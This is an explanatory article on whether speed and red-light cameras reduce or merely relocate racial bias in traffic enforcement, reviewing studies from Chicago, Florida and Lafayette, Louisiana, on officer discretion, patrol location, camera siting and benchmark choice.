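# Does automated traffic enforcement remove human bias or move it elsewhere?

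## How does a camera ticket replace an officer's decision?

Automated traffic enforcement uses cameras or sensors to detect traffic violations, so that a ticket can be issued without an officer stopping the car. Red-light cameras photograph cars that enter an intersection after the signal has changed. Speed cameras measure a car's speed by radar and photograph its license plate. The number of U.S. municipalities with red-light cameras fell from 533 in 2012 to 345 by 2020, according to *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study for the City of Chicago. Speed cameras are now spreading, and NPR reported in August that millions of drivers were encountering them for the first time or soon would (Rose, 2026, *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*).

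Cities install the cameras to prevent crashes, but another argument for them is that a ticket sent by mail requires no police stop. US officers make about 50,000 traffic stops on an average day, according to the law-journal blog post *Speeding into the Future*, and some stops have ended with an officer killing the driver. Studies in many states have also found that officers stop Black drivers disproportionately often. A camera ticket seems to involve no officer whose prejudices could affect who gets it.

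### What an officer decides

Officer discretion is a police officer's freedom to choose where to patrol, whom to stop and what to charge. The choice of where to patrol affects which drivers are stopped. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compared police records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops in 10 US cities with speed and location data from about 270,000 drivers. In each city, areas that housed 10% of the residents accounted for 56% to 76% of the speeding stops.

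Then the officer picks a car. Several may be over the limit at once, and the officer can often stop a driver for something else, such as a broken taillight. After seeing the driver's face and hearing the driver speak, the officer can give a warning, write down a lower speed than the radar showed, or charge the full offense. As Cai and colleagues point out, police typically keep no record of violations they take no action on, so it is hard to find out afterwards who benefited from leniency.

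A speed camera takes over only part of this work. In the Chicago police records from the same study, speeding was the stated reason for 3% of traffic stops (55,303 of about 1.74 million), and a speed camera could not have handled the rest.

### Chicago's program

Much of the evidence on cameras and bias comes from Chicago, which has one of the largest and longest-running camera programs in the country. The city authorized red-light cameras in July 2003 and switched on the first ones that November. It added speed cameras in August 2013, after the state allowed them near schools and parks. Private vendors install and maintain the equipment and check the images first. The vendors have been Redflex and then Conduent for red-light cameras, and American Traffic Solutions, now Verra Mobility, for speed cameras.

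Sutton and Tilahun, urban planning researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, studied the 289 red-light cameras and 149 speed cameras that operated throughout 2016–2019. These cameras produced 5,735,680 tickets in those four years, and just over 3 million of them went to owners of vehicles registered in the city.

Chicago added 50 speed cameras in 2025 and issued about 653,000 speed-camera tickets that year, nearly 26% more than in 2024, according to city finance data in Rossi's *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds* (2026). Rossi writes for Illinois Policy, a think tank that criticizes the city's reliance on camera revenue. Chicago also uses cameras downtown to catch drivers who block bus and bicycle lanes. A city panel agreed to expand that effort in October 2026, according to WTTW News' *Key City Panel Agrees to Expand Use of Cameras to Ticket Drivers* (2026).

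### The chain behind a camera ticket

A camera program replaces an officer's few minutes of judgment at the roadside with a long chain of decisions, most of them made by people who will never meet the driver. Upstream choices, such as where to put a camera or how large to make the fine, come before anyone observes a driver. Downstream choices come after the city has issued the ticket.

| Step | Traffic stop | Chicago speed camera | Type of choice |
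|---|---|---|---|
| Legal scope | Legislators define the offenses; the officer picks which to pursue | Legislators allow cameras only near schools and parks | Upstream |
| Place | Commanders assign patrols; the officer picks the spot | The city ranks eligible zones and selects sites | Upstream |
| Hours | The officer decides when during the shift to watch for speeders | A city ordinance sets the hours | Upstream |
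| Threshold | The officer judges how fast is too fast | The city sets one speed over the limit | Upstream |
| Penalty | The officer warns, reduces or charges in full | The city sets the fines and late fees | Upstream |
| Detection | The officer picks one car | Radar flags every car it records above the set speed | Upstream, through the settings |
| Review | The officer relies on what the officer saw | Reviewers check the images | In between |
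| Who is liable | The driver | The registered owner, under state law | Upstream |
| Response | The driver pays or goes to court | The owner pays, contests or does nothing | Downstream |
| Debt | The court pursues the unpaid fine | The city adds a late fee and pursues the debt | Downstream |

The chain of decisions behind a camera ticket starts with state law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0381*, in force since January 2026, confines speed cameras to safety zones, which reach an eighth of a mile from a school or park, and excludes Lake Shore Drive and controlled-access highways with eight or more lanes. It also forbids the city to make vendors' pay depend on the number of tickets or the revenue. *Speeding into the Future* reports that vendors in some cities have taken as much as half of every ticket, which rewards them for finding more violations.

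The city decides where cameras go. Chicago has about 1,500 eligible zones. Under the rules on the City of Chicago's *Children's Safety Zone Program & Automated Speed Enforcement* page, it may put cameras in no more than 20% of them, and each of six regions must contain at least 10% of the zones with cameras. According to the City of Chicago's *Automated Enforcement Program 2019 Annual Report*, a model ranks the zones by their crash records and the number of children who live nearby, and staff then consider speed studies, engineering constraints and geographic balance. The ranking is calculated, but people had to decide which crashes to count and how much weight to give them.

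A camera's hours of operation have a large effect on how many tickets it issues. School-zone cameras in Chicago run from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on school days, although state law would allow a longer day. Park cameras typically run from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. all year. Between 2016 and 2019, school-zone cameras made up 46% of the 149 speed cameras that Sutton and Tilahun studied but issued only 17.7% of the speed tickets, partly because they were on for much less time.

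The threshold is how far over the speed limit a vehicle must be going before the city acts. State law bars penalties at 5 mph or less over the limit. Chicago lowered its own threshold in 2021 and now fines owners $35 for 6 to 10 mph over and $100 for anything faster. A vehicle's first recorded violation brings only a warning.

When the radar on a Chicago speed camera picks up a car above the set speed, the system takes two photographs and a 12-second video. An employee of the vendor reviews them first, followed by the city's Department of Finance and then a contractor of that department. In 2019 the cameras captured 3,032,547 events, and reviewers confirmed 862,596 of them, or 28%, as violations. The city mailed only 799,087 tickets, because it cannot send one when it fails to match the plate to an address. Of those tickets, 332,163 carried no fine. People therefore still make a very large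 number of judgments, though in Illinois they judge evidence about a car and its plate.

Whether a camera program takes the driver's appearance into account depends as much on liability law as on equipment. The Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023) explains that a program needs no picture of the driver if the vehicle's owner is liable. Where the driver is liable, as in Arizona, staff have compared the camera's picture of the driver with a license photograph. Some jurisdictions have dismissed up to 20% of recorded violations because the driver's apparent gender did not match the owner's record.

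After the notice arrives, the owner has 21 days to contest the ticket by mail or in person, according to the City of Chicago's *Automated Speed Enforcement Frequently Asked Questions*. If the owner neither pays nor asks for a hearing, the city finds the owner liable by default. The owner then has another 21 days to challenge that finding, but only in person. After that, the owner can no longer contest the ticket, and the city can add a late fee as large as the fine, raising a $100 ticket to $200. The accepted defenses include theft of the car and a police ticket for speeding at nearly the same place and time, but they do not include somebody else having been the driver.

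Few owners request a hearing. In 2019 they requested 15,497 hearings on speed-camera tickets, about one for every thirty tickets that carried a fine, and the city recorded 1,443 tickets as overturned.

A late fee reaches the owner months after the violation, but the city set its amount before the car passed the camera. Only the owner's failure to pay on time comes later. An appeal takes place entirely after the ticket, and its outcome depends on whether the owner responds and whether a hearing officer accepts the defense. If bias does leave the roadside, it can therefore move into earlier decisions about sites, thresholds and fines, or into later differences in who contests a ticket, who wins and whose debt grows. The two would need different remedies, because a city can change a siting rule once for everybody, while unequal appeals result from thousands of separate cases.

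### Disparity, discrimination and the benchmark

A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination means treating people differently because of their group when their conduct is the same. Measuring a disparity in tickets requires a benchmark, a population to compare with a group's share of the tickets, and the result can depend entirely on the choice of benchmark.

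A hypothetical town has two neighborhoods, Eastside and Westside, with 500 households each. Its one speed camera is on the road that most Eastsiders take to work. In a month, the camera produces 60 tickets for Eastside households and 40 for Westside ones. Eastside gets 50% more tickets per household, so the camera looks unfair. But 12,000 of the cars that passed it came from Eastside and 8,000 from Westside, so each neighborhood received 5 tickets per 1,000 passing cars, and by that measure the camera looks fair. If a survey of every road in town then found that Eastsiders and Westsiders speed equally often, Eastside's 60 tickets would again look like too many. The likely reason would be exposure, meaning how much, and on which roads, a person drives past enforcement.

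These numbers are not enough to establish discrimination. The ticket counts would be the same whether the town chose that road because most of its crashes happen there or because of who lives in Eastside. Eastside bears a disparity in both cases, but only the second is discrimination.

In Chicago, Sutton and Tilahun found no statistically significant difference in tickets per passing vehicle between cameras in majority-Black areas and cameras in majority-White or other areas from 2016 to 2019, after controlling for features of the road and surroundings. Per household, however, majority-Black areas received more of both red-light and speed camera tickets.

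Research on police stops ran into the same difficulty earlier. Early studies compared stops with the general population and found large racial disparities, according to *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024). Later studies sent observers to the roadside to see who was driving. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) used the driving-age population, but warned that this doesn't account for differences in how much people drive or how well they obey traffic law.

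Even a carefully chosen benchmark may not show whether police discriminate. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied two standard tests to vehicle searches by 100 North Carolina police departments. One test compared how often officers searched drivers of each race, and the other compared how often those searches turned up contraband. In 42 departments, one test indicated discrimination against Black drivers and the other against white drivers.

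### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a device with no information about a driver's race cannot discriminate by race. Radar measures a car's speed, the threshold is the same for every car, and the fine depends on the speed. An officer can see the driver when choosing which car to stop and what to charge, but a camera makes neither choice. The hypothesis would be supported if the racial mix of drivers ticketed by a camera closely matched the mix of drivers on that road, or better, of those who speed on it, while police stops on comparable roads did not. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, made a comparison of this kind and found that camera tickets matched the racial mix of road users better than police stops did. Evidence against the hypothesis would be a difference in tickets between groups who pass the same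 camera at the same speeds, which could arise if, for example, reviewers dismissed some owners' violations more readily than others'.

The rival hypothesis is that people still make the choices around the camera, and that those choices can produce unequal results however evenly the device works. Evidence for this would include cameras being more common in some neighborhoods than speeding or crashes there justify, or owners with the same number of violations paying very different sums because some missed a deadline. The hypothesis would be weaker if cameras were placed according to crashes and speeding regardless of who lives nearby, and if late fees and successful appeals were spread evenly across groups.

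The Federal Highway Administration says in its guide that automated enforcement may reduce bias because it does not pick out speeders by their characteristics, but that site selection and penalties can still raise concerns about equity. Both can be true at once, so the most widely quoted kind of figure, tickets per household or per resident, cannot distinguish the two effects. A high rate in one neighborhood could come from more driving, more speeding, more cameras or longer camera hours, and only a comparison that holds some of these fixed can separate them.

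## How much racial bias does officer discretion produce?

A camera can remove only the bias that officers bring to traffic enforcement, so the size of that bias limits the potential gain from automation. The most detailed evidence on whom officers cite and what they charge comes from Florida, where researchers found ways to estimate drivers' speeds without accepting every speed that officers reported. The evidence on patrols comes from 10 cities in other states, including Chicago.

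### Whom to cite

Police records can hide bias in whom officers stop because the records leave out speeders who were let pass. Suppose an officer stops Black drivers at 10 mph over the limit and white drivers only at 20 mph over, then tickets everyone stopped. The officer will look fair because the records will show the same ticketing rate for both groups.

Stop records contain modest racial gaps in citation rates. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* estimated the chance that a typical man in his twenties stopped for speeding would get a citation rather than a warning or nothing. It was 72% for a white man, 75% for a Black man and 77% for a Hispanic man.

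Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, avoided the problem by measuring drivers' speed before any officer stepped in. They studied 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida between August 2017 and August 2020. Lyft's app transmits a driver's location every 10 seconds, and the distance between two readings gives the car's speed. Their analysis covers 19,356,683 readings, randomly sampled from more than 40 billion.

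The researchers matched the drivers to state records of speeding tickets by license number and time of stop. To decide which speed reading had prompted each ticket, they looked at the minutes before the stop. They preferred readings from a road with the speed limit that the officer had written down, then chose the fastest of those, breaking ties by choosing the one nearest in time to the stop.

Florida's voter records include self-reported race, but only 45.7% of the drivers were registered voters. For the rest, the researchers trained a model to predict race from names, home locations and profile photographs. "Minority" here means Black, Hispanic, or Asian and Pacific Islander. If the model's errors were unrelated to ticketing, they would make the measured gap too small by putting some drivers in the wrong group.

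Police were 24 to 33% more likely to ticket a minority driver than a white driver traveling at the same speed in the same place and at the same time. Minority drivers also paid 23 to 34% more in fines. These figures are ranges because they come from both conventional regressions and a machine-learning method.

The average gap is small. Even the largest estimate amounts to roughly one extra speeding ticket in 28 years of full-time driving, and about one extra dollar a year in fines. But the Lyft drivers were not speeding in 85.3% of the readings, and in another 11.3% they were speeding so slightly that officers seldom act. Nearly all of the difference must come from the remaining 3.4%, where the gap per reading is far larger than the average.

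The headline figure also seems to mix the question of how police would have treated the minority drivers had they been white with the question of how police would have treated the white drivers had they belonged to a minority. A discrimination lawsuit depends on the first. The two answers could differ because minority drivers in the sample tended to be younger and to drive different cars, and probably drove in different areas.

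Lyft drivers in Florida are also an unusual group, because they have a financial reason to avoid traffic violations and speed less than other people. The sample contained only about 1,400 speeding citations, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), which limits how far the results can be broken down. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center at the University of Chicago, cautions in a summary that the findings may not hold for other drivers or other states. The study could well understate the bias ordinary drivers face, since they speed more and so give officers more chances to use discretion, but that is a guess.

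### What to charge

In most Florida counties the fine for speeding is $135 at 9 mph over the limit and $205 at 10 mph over, according to UCLA Economics' *Racial Bias in Policing*. An officer who clocks a car at 15 over can save the driver $70 by writing 9 over on the ticket.

Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, studied how Florida Highway Patrol officers used this discretion between 2005 and 2015, with a final sample of 2,122,555 speeding tickets from 1,851 officers. More than 30% of the tickets were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, and fewer than 1% were for 8 or 10 (Goncalves and Mello, *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?*, Econofact, 2021). Economists call a pile-up at the edge of a cutoff "bunching". Drivers keeping to 9 over could not have caused it, because about a third of the officers wrote almost no tickets at that speed. Of the tickets given to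 White drivers, 34% were for 9 mph over, compared with 25% of those given to Black and Hispanic drivers.

Minority drivers might simply have been going faster, and the tickets give only the speed that the officer chose to charge. Goncalves and Mello's solution was to use the strict officers as speedometers. Since these officers gave no discounts, the speeds on their tickets should be close to the real ones. The authors then compared strict and lenient officers who worked in the same county on similar shifts, and calculated a difference between two differences:

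(white drivers' share of 9 mph tickets from lenient officers − their share from strict officers) − (minority drivers' share from lenient officers − their share from strict officers)

As a hypothetical example, suppose strict officers write tickets for 9 mph over the limit to 2% of drivers of any race, while lenient officers write them to 52% of white drivers and 42% of minority drivers. Meeting a lenient officer raises the chance of getting such a ticket by 50 percentage points for white drivers and 40 for minority drivers, so the estimate of discrimination is 10 points. In the Florida data, the estimate was about 6 points.

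The method works only if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Goncalves and Mello found that, among officers working in the same places at the same times, leniency did not predict how many tickets an officer wrote or what share went to minority drivers. Among drivers ticketed by strict officers, however, minority drivers were going roughly 1 mph faster. In the published paper's appendix, Goncalves and Mello calculated that differences in speed accounted for 11% of the gap they had estimated, or 41% under the most extreme assumptions they could make.

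Their records contain no warnings, so the estimate of bias is probably too low. If an officer tickets a minority driver but would have given a white driver only a warning, the ticketed driver is likely to be a mild case who gets the discount. Such drivers would make officers look more generous to minorities than they are.

White drivers might also ask for a break more often. If that explained the gap, officers who were equally lenient to white drivers should have shown about the same racial gap. But in the 2018 draft, half of the variation in discrimination between officers remained after the authors controlled for leniency to white drivers.

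Goncalves and Mello estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. An officer at the 90th percentile of discrimination was more than 10 percentage points more likely to give the discount to a white driver than to a minority driver, according to a summary by Dartmouth, Mello's university. The gap was more than twice as large for Hispanic drivers as for Black drivers. In the American Economic Association's *More than a few bad apples* (2021), Mello said that officers somewhat favored drivers from their own groups, with Black officers the most lenient to Black drivers and Hispanic officers more lenient to Hispanic drivers. An officer's age, experience and education were essentially no help in predicting discrimination.

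### Prejudice or prediction

Economists distinguish two reasons why an officer might treat drivers differently by race. In taste-based discrimination, a theory Gary Becker set out in 1957, the officer prefers to punish one group more, even if this serves no aim of the job, such as road safety. In statistical discrimination, the officer uses race to guess at something unseen, such as the driver's risk of crashing. Both count as discrimination. Better information about drivers might change the behavior of an officer who is guessing, but not of one who is prejudiced.

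Aggarwal and colleagues used accident and reoffending rates to test the statistical explanation, that officers ticketed minority drivers more readily because those drivers were more dangerous. If that were true, minority drivers should have crashed or sped again more often than white drivers, but the rates for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. They inferred that animus, meaning hostility toward minorities, caused the gap.

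Earlier research commonly found that minorities reoffend more. According to a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, such figures may partly reflect how heavily police watch each group. A person who speeds again enters the official statistics only if an officer writes another ticket.

The test rules out the possibility that officers are predicting risk accurately. It does not rule out the possibility that they wrongly believe minority drivers are more dangerous, which would produce the same pattern without any hostility. Officers may also care about things other than crashes, a difficulty that also arises in research on vehicle searches. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* estimated that officers in North Carolina searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less suspicion than white drivers, but acknowledged that legitimate concerns for officer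 safety could explain part of the difference.

Goncalves and Mello tested whether a practical motive could explain the racial gap in speeding discounts. The officers they studied usually knew the driver's speed, so they did not need to guess at guilt, but they might have given discounts to avoid a day in traffic court. They found signs that officers did this. That motive could not explain the racial gap, because discounts discouraged minority drivers from contesting tickets more than they discouraged white drivers, so officers trying to avoid court should have given minority drivers more discounts.

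That supports a taste-based explanation, though "animus" may be too strong a word for most of the officers. In the 2018 draft, the median officer's gap was about 3 percentage points, which Goncalves and Mello thought an officer might not notice. They thought the officers with the widest gaps were much less likely to be unaware of them.

Officers do seem to consider risk in other ways. *Police Discretion and Public Safety* (Gonçalves and Mello, 2023) found that if all drivers had received discounts, those whom Florida troopers fined in full would have reoffended about 15% more often than those who got discounts. This is the best argument for officer discretion, because officers can be lenient with drivers who are unlikely to reoffend. But large fines deterred the riskier drivers least. Gonçalves and Mello estimated that charging every driver the full fine would have cut reoffending by 2.2%.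 So the discounts did not improve safety, although ending them would have raised fines for many drivers of every race.

### Where to patrol

Both Florida studies compare drivers in similar places at similar times, so their main estimates leave out the effect of where officers work, which can be large. Goncalves and Mello's six-point estimate applies to lenient officers, who wrote about two-thirds of the tickets, so it comes to roughly four points across all tickets. The raw gap between white and minority drivers was nine points. Much of the remaining gap reflects geography, because the strictest officers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers.

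In simulated reforms, removing the 5% of officers who discriminated most barely narrowed the racial gap. This was partly because very biased officers also tended to be very lenient, so minority drivers then met stricter officers instead. Moving lenient officers to counties with more minority drivers reduced the gap by 91%, even though no officer became less prejudiced. In practice, officers might behave differently after a transfer, and more leniency could mean more speeding.

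Cai and colleagues used driving data from about 25 million trips in 2019 and early 2020 to compare where police patrolled with where people sped. For each police beat, a small patrol area, they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) over the limit, excluding highways. That share had almost no relationship with the racial makeup of the beat's residents (a correlation of 0.04), but the locations of police stops were more closely related to racial makeup.

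Cai and colleagues measured the difference with a model that multiplies the expected number of stops in a beat by e^(βr), where r is the proportion of residents who are non-white and β is estimated for each city after adjusting for driving time and speeding. If β is zero, race makes no difference. Averaged over the 10 cities, β was 0.34. At that value, a beat where 75% of residents are non-white would have about 1.2 times as many speeding stops as a beat where 75% are white, for the same driving (e^(0.34 × 0.5) ≈ 1.2). The average was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

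The national average is a poor guide to any one city because the results vary widely. In Mesa, Arizona, β was 2.16, which implies nearly three times as many stops in the 75% non-white beat. In Houston it was −1.18, which implies about 45% fewer. The Houston result is shaky, since it disappeared under a different statistical model. Still, several cities concentrated speeding enforcement in whiter neighborhoods.

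Cai and colleagues had no data on drivers' race, so they could not test whether officers treated individual drivers unequally. They found that the racial mix of drivers stopped for speeding closely followed that of the beat's residents (a correlation of 0.83). The choice of beat therefore largely determined the racial mix of stopped drivers. In a segregated city where police make most of their speeding stops in areas that hold a tenth of the residents, a small change in which areas they choose can substantially change that mix.

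For traffic stops of all kinds, β was positive in all 10 cities and averaged 1.33, or nearly twice as many stops in the 75% non-white beat. This larger gap may partly reflect differences in violations, because the study did not measure how often people committed offenses other than speeding, such as driving with broken taillights.

These findings don't show that police commanders meant to target anyone. Cai and colleagues stress that the patterns may be unintended results of many policy choices, and enforcement was heavier where people sped more. But a disparity caused by where police enforce speed limits can persist even after every officer starts treating drivers equally at the roadside. Aggarwal and colleagues recommend speed cameras to reduce selective enforcement, and the Ford School's account of their advice includes the condition that cities place the cameras appropriately.

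## Do cameras ticket a different mix of drivers than officers do?

In Chicago, they do. Cameras there ticket Black drivers slightly more often than those drivers' share of the traffic would predict, while police stop Black drivers far more often. But the Chicago data compare camera tickets with police stops made for many reasons. A much smaller comparison from Lafayette, Louisiana, covers only speeding tickets, from both cameras and officers, and shows a narrower and less certain racial gap.

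### Chicago's cameras and patrols

To judge whether a road's tickets reflect the mix of drivers who use it, researchers need to know who drives there. Xu and colleagues used estimates from Replica, a company that models travel from cellphone locations, covering about 46 million trips in the Chicago metropolitan area on one representative day in 2020, before the pandemic. Phone location data do not include race, so the estimates rely on the racial makeup of each traveler's home census block group, a small cluster of blocks.

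*Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (Dean, 2024) describes how researchers compared these estimates with 2019 Chicago records of nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 tickets from roughly 160 cameras. On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for about 54% of the camera tickets and about 70% of the police stops. On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for just under half of the camera tickets and fewer than 20% of the stops.

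The 70% is the Black share of all police stops on such a road. The University of Sydney's *Black drivers in Chicago more likely to be stopped by police* (2024) wrongly describes it as a Black driver's probability of being stopped. The chance that police will stop any one driver on any one trip is tiny.

Rates make the comparison clearer. Suppose 1,000 drivers use a road, 500 of them Black, and police stop 100 of the drivers. If 70 of those 100 are Black, police have stopped 14% of the Black drivers and 6% of the others, so Black drivers' relative rate is 14/6, or about 2.3. If a camera on the same road produces 100 tickets, with 54 for Black drivers and 46 for others, the relative rate is 54/46, or about 1.2. The general formula is:

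relative rate = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Black drivers were overrepresented in both police stops and camera tickets, but much less so in camera tickets. After accounting for each group's share of the drivers on the road, Black drivers were stopped by police about 133% more often than other drivers and ticketed by cameras about 17% more often.

The figures for white drivers imply an even wider gap in police stops. If half the drivers on a road are white but fewer than 20% of the stops involve them, police stop the other drivers at more than four times the rate for white drivers. This ratio is probably higher than the 2.3 for Black drivers because the 2.3 compares Black drivers with all other drivers, including Hispanic drivers, whom police may also stop more often than white drivers.

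The gap also varied with the mix of traffic. The University of Sydney reports that it did not hold on streets where Black drivers made up more than 70% of the traffic, although Xu told Dean that Black drivers were overrepresented among stops everywhere in the city. Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, because on a road where 80% of drivers are Black, a relative rate of 1.2 would give Black drivers about 83% of the camera tickets, which is hard to distinguish from their share of traffic.

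### How far the Chicago numbers can be trusted

Police record the race of each driver they stop, but a camera ticket identifies only a car and its owner's address. Researchers comparing stops with tickets therefore predicted race from the census tract to which the city mailed each ticket, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. This method cannot detect differences between residents of the same tract. If Black residents of a half-Black tract received 70% of its tickets, the method would still attribute only 50% to them.

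A hypothetical road shows how much this could matter. Half its drivers are Black, and they receive 70% of both camera tickets and police stops. Half the drivers come from tracts that are 90% Black and half from tracts that are 10% Black. Out of every 100 camera tickets, 66 go to the mostly Black tracts (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30) and 34 to the others. Researchers who estimate drivers' race from the makeup of their tracts would attribute only about 63% of the tickets to Black drivers (0.66 × 90% + 0.34 × 10%). With tracts that are 75% and 25% Black, the same calculation gives 55%, which is almost what Xu and colleagues measured.

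A measured share of 54% would mean a true share of about 56% if the tracts were 90% and 10% Black, but about 66% if they were 75% and 25% Black. Chicago is one of the most segregated large cities in the country, so the true share is probably closer to 56%. Still, some of the gap between the cameras' 54% and the police's 70% may come from how race was measured.

Cameras and police also focus on different offenses. Speed cameras record speeding, which is the stated reason for very few of Chicago's police stops. More than half of the city's stops in 2023 concerned license plates, registration or equipment, according to *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024). Levinson, a transport researcher at the University of Sydney, coauthored the Chicago study.

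The study's abstract refers to stops for moving violations, such as speeding or running a light, which would exclude stops for expired plates. But the study counts nearly 650,000 stops, more than the 570,000 or so stops of every kind that Levinson gives for 2023, after years of growth. The data therefore probably include stops for other violations too. Drivers with less money may be more likely to have an expired registration or a broken taillight, so a racial gap in those stops could partly reflect a gap in income. But police still choose whether to spend their time on taillights, and on which roads.

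In the University of Sydney announcement, Levinson responded to the objection that Black drivers might simply break more traffic laws. He argued that camera tickets show roughly how often each group commits violations. If Black drivers commit 54% of the violations on a road but account for 70% of the stops, their driving cannot explain the whole gap. Comparing police stops with camera tickets instead of road users lowers the relative rate from 2.3 to about 2.0, which is still large. Levinson said this argument assumes that other traffic violations follow the same racial pattern as camera violations. That assumption is reasonable for dangerous driving but much weaker for registration and equipment violations.

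The small excess in camera tickets has no settled explanation. Nebiyou Tilahun, another coauthor, told the University of Illinois Chicago that something the researchers did not examine, such as drivers' ages, might explain it. It could also come from error in the phone estimates. The excess would disappear if Black drivers made up 54% of the traffic on those roads rather than the estimated 50%.

Drivers of different races may also speed at different rates, but the evidence conflicts. Cai and colleagues found almost no link between a beat's racial makeup and speeding. Eger, Fortner and Slade (2015), in *The Policy of Enforcement*, cite a 1996 report that found no difference in speeding between Black and white drivers on Maryland highways, and a 2001 survey of the New Jersey Turnpike that found Black drivers more likely to speed, especially at very high speeds.

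Levinson calls the cameras "equal opportunity ticketers" and writes that they have no racial bias, but the data do not support so broad a claim. Comparing tickets with the drivers on the same road takes each camera's location as given, so it cannot show whether the placement of cameras is biased. Xu and colleagues leave that possibility open.

### Speed vans in Lafayette

*Man vs. machine* (Quintanar, 2017) avoids two of the problems in the Chicago data because it compares camera and officer tickets for the same offense, speeding, and has data on the drivers the cameras caught. The study covers Lafayette, Louisiana, a city of about 120,000 people, about 31% of whom are Black. Lafayette introduced speed cameras in October 2007, including two in vans that parked around the city. Each day the city sent the vans to sites picked at random from an approved list, without telling the public where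 they would be.

The vans photographed drivers as well as license plates. Quintanar took drivers' race and sex from the photographs and compared them with the details officers had entered on their own speeding tickets. The sample of 1,914 daytime tickets, from October 2007 to February 2008, combined every speeding ticket from the city's police with a random 15% of the vans' tickets, in roughly equal numbers. Quintanar left out the fixed cameras at intersections because drivers knew where they were and could slow down.

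The reasoning is that a van tickets every car that passes it at more than 5 mph over the limit, so its tickets show who is speeding. An officer can stop only some speeders. If officers pay no attention to race, then

Pr(driver is Black | ticket from an officer) = Pr(driver is Black | ticket from a van)

and likewise for women. Quintanar tested this with a regression that controlled for zip code, speed limit, speed over the limit, time of day and day of the week. A driver with a police ticket was 7.7 percentage points more likely to be Black than a driver with a van ticket, and 13.5 points more likely to be a woman.

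The result for women surprised many people, since drivers tend to believe that men get more tickets. It held up when Quintanar looked at different kinds of street separately, with a gap of 19.5 points on main city streets and 33.8 points on neighborhood streets.

The racial gap was not statistically significant on either main or neighborhood streets. The estimated share of Black drivers was 1.4 points lower among police tickets than among van tickets on main streets, and 4.0 points higher on neighborhood streets. Quintanar also found no significant racial gap within any single zip code or among drivers going at least 11 mph over the limit.

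These smaller comparisons are too imprecise to show that officers treated Black drivers equally. The neighborhood estimate rests on 340 tickets and has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction, so it is compatible with a gap of 7.7 points. The full-sample result may also be less certain than it looks. Quintanar calculated its margin of error by treating the four zip codes as the independent units, and that method tends to understate the margin of error when there are so few units.

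### Did officers and vans see the same speeders?

Quintanar's method works only if the vans and the officers were watching the same population of speeders. The city chose each day's van sites at random, but this helps less than it seems to because the list began with places that had known speeding problems, mostly busy roads. Supervisors sent officers to particular areas, often after neighborhood complaints about speeding, and officers favored streets near schools. Quintanar's averages for each zip code clearly show these differences.

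| Zip code | Average speed limit, vans | Average speed limit, officers | Black drivers, vans | Black drivers, officers | Women, vans | Women, officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70501 | 49 mph | 28 mph | 27% | 35% | 32% | 50% |
| 70503 | 40 mph | 32 mph | 14% | 7% | 47% | 60% |
| 70506 | 49 mph | 31 mph | 22% | 21% | 36% | 58% |
| 70508 | 38 mph | 36 mph | 13% | 15% | 55% | 54% |

The Black share of police tickets was well above the Black share of van tickets only in 70501, the poorest of the four zip codes, where 71.8% of residents are Black. Vans and officers also worked on very different roads there, with average speed limits 21 mph apart. In 70508, where the speed limits were almost the same, Black drivers and women each received nearly the same share of van tickets as of police tickets. The figures for 70503 mean little because officers wrote only 15 tickets there.

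About 56% of the vans' tickets were for 10 mph or less over the limit, compared with about 2% of the officers' tickets. An officer who spends several minutes writing one ticket has good reason to wait for a faster car. It is therefore fairer to compare only drivers going at least 11 mph over the limit, and the racial gap among those drivers is not statistically significant.

Quintanar gives several reasons for the assumption. Officers and vans usually worked within a block or two of each other, and people who live on neighborhood streets must use the nearby main roads. The gap between officers and vans grew when Quintanar left out school zones. Quintanar also argues that officers worked near mostly white schools and in white neighborhoods, so any difference in location should have raised the white share of police tickets. That argument is hard to accept for the whole city, since more than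 a third of police tickets came from ZIP code 70501.

The result for women may also have an explanation other than bias. If women do more of the driving to and from school, officers near schools would encounter more of them than camera vans on fast roads would. Excluding school zones should have removed much of this effect, but the gap persisted, so school driving probably doesn't explain all of it. However, the gap fell to 4.4 points when Quintanar dropped two of the four zip codes.

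Race is missing from about a quarter of the van tickets but recorded on nearly all of the police tickets. If Black drivers were harder to identify in the vans' photographs, the data would understate the Black share of van tickets and make the officers look more biased than they were.

Quintanar also used the "veil of darkness" test, which doesn't rely on the vans. Officers can see a driver's race more easily in daylight than at night. Because drivers at noon may differ from drivers at midnight, the test uses only the hours around sunrise and sunset. At 6 p.m. in Lafayette it is light in October and dark in November, but the people driving home from work are much the same. If officers use race, the Black share of their tickets should be higher when it is light.

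In a regression on 266 police tickets, daylight raised the chance that the ticketed driver was Black by 11 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant result, and the chance that the driver was a woman by about 30 points. Daylight made no significant difference to whom the vans ticketed, as one would expect from machines that ticket every speeder.

The police sample contained only 15 tickets from after dark, and four of those went to Black drivers. If two more of the 15 had gone to Black drivers, their share would have been 40% instead of 27%. The daylight test is consistent with bias, but it adds little evidence about race.

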